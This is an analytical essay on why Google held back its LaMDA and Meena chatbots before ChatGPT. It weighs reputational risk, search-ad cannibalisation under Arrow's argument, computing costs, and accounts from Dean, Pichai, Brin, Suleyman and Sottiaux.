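Google earns money from Search when people click on the advertisements beside the results. Someone looking for running shoes for flat feet might open five links before choosing a pair, and one or two of those may be advertisements. If a chatbot names a good pair, that person has less reason to click on anything. When a company's new product takes revenue from its existing one, this is called cannibalisation. Google had a lot to lose from it, since advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, according to Grant and Metz.

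Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, said Google had a "business model issue" because people who get the perfect answer to every query won't click on advertisements. Awadallah was running Vectara, a startup building similar technology, so he had an interest in believing Google was stuck. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, described a second loss in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*: people who get a complete answer have less need to click around the web, and so less need to return to Google.

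Awadallah and Dean disagree about whether accuracy would have solved Google's problem. Dean was worried about errors, so by his account a perfectly accurate chatbot would have been safe to launch, while Awadallah sees it as the worst case.

The loss would also have depended on what people asked. Search already answered some questions directly in 2022, such as whether beauticians stand a lot at work, and this probably costs Google little because few advertisers want to appear beside such answers. Google also didn't lose a click when somebody asked ChatGPT for a poem. Chatbots may be able to carry advertising too, although TheWrap thought a sales pitch straight after an answer would feel "slimy". OpenAI had advertising plans by December 2025, but Altman was postponing them to concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

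### Arrow's argument

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does. All of the newcomer's profit from the innovation is a gain, but if the innovation replaces the monopolist's existing profit, the monopolist gains only the difference. Arrow was writing about inventions that make production cheaper, but the reasoning also applies to new products.

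Suppose a chatbot would replace search engines completely and earn slightly more than they do. The figures are invented.

| | Startup | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without the chatbot | $0 | $60 billion |
| Profit with the chatbot | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Gain | $70 billion | $10 billion |
| Gain minus $20 billion to develop and launch it | +$50 billion | −$10 billion |

The startup should launch and Google should not, even though the chatbot would earn both companies the same amount and nobody's reputation is at risk.

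This changes if Google can no longer keep its old profit by waiting. Suppose a rival has launched, and Google's profit will fall to $15 billion if it does nothing but only to $40 billion if it launches its own chatbot. Launching gains Google $25 billion and costs $20 billion, so it should launch. It will still have much less than before the rival appeared, but $5 billion more than if it had waited.

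Google's hurry after ChatGPT is therefore equally consistent with cannibalisation and the reputational argument, because in both a rival gives Google more to lose by waiting. The two reasons can also add up. In the earlier worked example, Google stood to gain $1 billion from launching and to lose $10 billion from a serious error. If Google had cut the chance of that error to 8%, the expected loss would be $800 million and it should launch. If the chatbot also took $300 million from search advertising, Google would be $100 million worse off and should wait, although neither loss alone would outweigh the gain.

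Google invented much of this technology, which is a difficulty for Arrow's argument. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design on which both LaMDA and ChatGPT are based. One might have expected a company that wanted to avoid replacing its own profits to spend less on such research. But in April 2026 Pichai told Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe who hosts the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, that Google had immediately used transformers in Search, where the models BERT and MUM produced some of the biggest improvements in quality of that period. So Google quickly released the uses that strengthened Search and held back the one that might have replaced it. Arrow's argument would predict this, but so would Dean's, because a model that helps rank web pages doesn't give users false answers of its own.

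Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, has acknowledged the incentive. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, he called disrupting the company's own core business the "classic innovator's dilemma" and said, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." He was describing Google's strategy in 2026 and did not say that the dilemma had delayed LaMDA. Dias (2026), in *Nothing Is On Fire At Google*, argued in October that the company's incentives might still keep it protecting Search.

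### The researchers who wanted to release LaMDA

In March 2023, *The Wall Street Journal* published the most detailed account of Google's refusals, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind LaMDA, asked Google to give outside researchers access to their chatbot. They also tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once saying that the program did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards.

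Pichai personally asked Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas to stay, but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 to found Character, a company whose chatbots play famous figures such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Character released its software in 2022, before Google released Bard.

The *Journal* reports that years of controversy had made executives wary of what public demonstrations could do to Google's reputation and to its search advertising business. The concern about advertising may not be evidence of cannibalisation, because the controversies were about bias, accuracy and Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, not clicks. A scandal that made people stop trusting Search would also reduce advertising revenue, which is Dean's argument.

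Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, supports Dean more directly. He told the *Journal* that Google's leaders had rejected even a limited release of Meena because it fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had also given safety and bias as its reasons in its January 2020 blog post. In December 2022 Nemade, who no longer worked at Google and had no obvious reason to defend it, also said that "Google thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation", as TheWrap reported. His two statements are compatible, because biased or offensive replies might damage a company's reputation.

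Concern about advertising revenue does not easily explain Google's refusal to give outside researchers access. A few hundred academics using the chatbot would not have measurably changed Google's revenue, but they could have published its worst replies.

Lemoine said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but decided against it after his conclusions about LaMDA's sentience caused controversy inside the company. If so, Google held LaMDA back because of that dispute, and might otherwise have accepted the risk of wrong answers then. But the *Journal* names only Lemoine as the source, and he had reason to see his own role as important.

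Google also had to consider publishers, because a program that condenses many web pages into one paragraph could take visitors away from those pages. The company already had long-running disputes with news outlets. Executives said internally that generated answers should not upset website owners and that source links would help. This is a good reason to be careful about putting answers into Search, but a weaker one for withholding a separate chatbot.

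Google's reply to the *Journal* was close to what Dean had told staff. A spokesman said that a research prototype was still far from something reliable and safe enough for everyday use. Although Google had begun to move faster by then, it still said it had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups. It also said that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that it had wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect because there was now so much excitement.

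### A poor search engine

Dean gave a somewhat different reason in his interview with Patel. He said Google had judged chatbots as search tools and overlooked their other uses. Employees could use Meena internally before ChatGPT came out, and those working from home during the pandemic enjoyed chatting with it over lunch. But Dean said such models were "not near that bar" for accuracy and might also say offensive things.

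Dean had defended the decision in December 2022, but here he partly admitted an error. Both accounts can be true, and Google's habit of thinking about search might explain both, because a company used to judging answers by their accuracy would notice a chatbot's mistakes before its other uses.

Google had evidence of those other uses. Its employees were choosing to have lunch with Meena, and AI Test Kitchen let people ask LaMDA to break down a task. Elizabeth Reid, then a vice president of search, told the *Journal* that Google had been demonstrating search products with generated answers internally since early 2022. She thought generative AI would be most useful for queries with "no one right answer". Like OpenAI, Google probably underestimated how many people would want these things.

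Dean had an interest in defending Google when he recorded the interview in December 2024, because he was its chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini models. He argued that taking its time had been "not a bad path". The remarks became news again on 6 August 2026, with Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026). Google had announced his departure the day before, so readers could mistake them for a former employee's candid account. Dean is still not entirely independent of Google, which is investing in his new startup, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

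The argument also became simpler as people repeated it. IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Dean as saying that Google did not launch the chatbot because people inside the company thought it was no better than Search. Dean himself also mentioned the chatbot's offensive replies and the uses Google had overlooked.

### Two laboratories and a shortage of computing power

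Until 2023 Google had two major AI laboratories: Google Brain, which had grown up inside the company, and DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Google merged them that year under Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. He told Fortune that having two groups was "getting complicated" and that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects, according to Lichtenberg. He had an interest in presenting the merger as necessary, but the pressure on computing power was real, and other companies were also spending billions on it.

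This could explain why Google's models were weaker than they might have been, but it explains less well why Google did not release the model it had. LaMDA was working by January 2022, and Google later built a public chatbot from it without waiting for the merger. After ChatGPT's release, Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz's account of a 2025 WIRED report based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, who helped lead the work, said Google wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Bard opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT, so the organisation was capable of releasing a chatbot once its leaders wanted to.

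The model was also expensive to run. A large language model performs calculations with its parameters for every word it writes, and LaMDA wrote several drafts of each reply and discarded all but one. The cost grows with the number of users, so it would have been a bigger problem if Google had offered the chatbot to everyone who used Search. Google had faced this problem before with speech recognition. Pichai told Collison that the technology worked well, but the company did not have enough chips to offer it to two billion people, which was part of the reason Google designed its own chips.

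Cost is a good explanation for why Bard used a smaller model, which Pichai said needed much less computing power, but not for why Google had no public chatbot at all. A waiting list limits the cost as well as the risk, and OpenAI paid for ChatGPT with far less money than Google had. None of the quoted answers from the December meeting mentions cost.

### Pichai and Brin look back

In October 2025 Pichai discussed the delay at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* has the longest quotation. He said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, but that it "still had a lot of issues" and there was "a lot of risk putting it out at that point". He added that Google had not reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product".

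City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that Pichai said Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI. City AM quotes only those two words and paraphrases the rest, and the words do not appear in NDTV's quotation. Pichai may have used them elsewhere in the conversation, or City AM may have taken them from earlier coverage. The December 2022 coverage has the same problem, since several outlets credited Pichai with an argument but quoted only Dean making it. However, Pichai's directly quoted remark about what people would have accepted from Google is close to that argument in substance.

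Sergey Brin gave a blunter account at Stanford University in December 2025. In the university's transcript of *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) says Google "for sure messed up". He says that after publishing the transformer paper, it "underinvested", did not take the technology seriously enough and did not necessarily invest in scaling up computing power. It was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a "super smart insight".

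Brin's remark is the plainest support for Dean's explanation among those made since 2022, and Brin had less reason than Pichai to defend the delay. He was criticising the company he co-founded, at a time when its AI was doing well enough that the criticism would do little harm. But he was not closely involved in running Google when executives were turning down De Freitas and Shazeer, and he did not say whether Google feared that dumb replies would harm users, harm its reputation or be embarrassing.

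In the same talk, Brin also expressed the opposite regret, saying he had tried to commercialise Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, before they were polished or cheap enough. He advised students to develop an idea further before outside expectations forced them to deliver it. It is much easier to tell in hindsight that Google launched Glass too early and its chatbot too late.

Pichai put more weight on the technology in his April 2026 interview with Collison. He called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT, but said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". LaMDA had not been fully trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, in which people compare a model's answers and further training favors the kind they prefer. LaMDA's fine-tuning had also used people's ratings,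 but mainly to choose among draft replies. About one reply in twenty still broke a rule in Google's safety tests.

If LaMDA was simply too toxic, a startup should have held it back too, and Google's size isn't needed to explain the delay. However, Pichai kept part of the argument about size by adding that Google's history in search had given it a higher bar. His standard was also flexible, because Google launched Bard a few months after ChatGPT despite its own reviewers' objections. He guessed that in another universe Google would have shipped its chatbot "nine months later or something like that". If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, competition brought Bard forward by about five months.

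Pichai also thought luck played a part. OpenAI could use GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, to see its models' progress in writing code, a signal Google may have missed. He compared ChatGPT to YouTube, which appeared while Google was building its own video search. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presents YouTube as an example of a successful late entry, but in the transcript Pichai uses it to show that consumer internet companies should expect surprises.

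He did not say that Google delayed the chatbot because it might take business from Search. On the future of Search, he said chatbots were far from a "zero-sum game" and that Search and Gemini would overlap in some ways and diverge in others. He may believe this, but a chief executive whose company depends on search advertising would be unlikely to tell an interviewer that he had held back a better product to protect that business.

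### Accounts from rivals, and LMChat

Two former insiders who now work for competitors mention the threat to Search. One is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. He said "we couldn't launch LaMDA" and that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who objected that it would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would "undermine our search business". The other half thought it was the future of search. ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* reports his remarks but contradicts itself about whether he was still at Google when ChatGPT came out, though he says he wanted to launch LaMDA himself. In his account, the same sceptics raised concerns about safety and accuracy and about the search business, so they may not have clearly separated the two.

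In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, posted on X that DeepMind had built something very like ChatGPT a year before OpenAI released it. DeepMind first called it LMChat. Sottiaux said that Google was too nervous to release it and that DeepMind was not allowed to launch products that might disrupt Google's business, according to a Chinese translation of his posts, *赛博义父Tibo爆料* (Jay, 2026). He had worked on the project himself. But he left for OpenAI in 2024, and saying that Google's management was too timid to use its own invention makes his new employer look good.

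The ban on disruptive products, if he described it accurately, is the most direct evidence that Google was protecting its existing business. The nervousness he mentioned could have had many causes, including fear for the company's reputation. IT之家 is more specific, reporting that Google shelved LMChat because it might compete with Search. Jay adds a similar explanation in paraphrase, but the translated post does not say that concern about Search caused the nervousness.

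Sottiaux, replying to a post about Dean's interview, said the project Dean described was LMChat. Dean had named Meena, which Google built outside DeepMind, so they may have been talking about different chatbots. The ban might explain why LMChat was held back, but a rule about what DeepMind could launch would not have stopped Google from releasing LaMDA, the chatbot employees asked about in December 2022.
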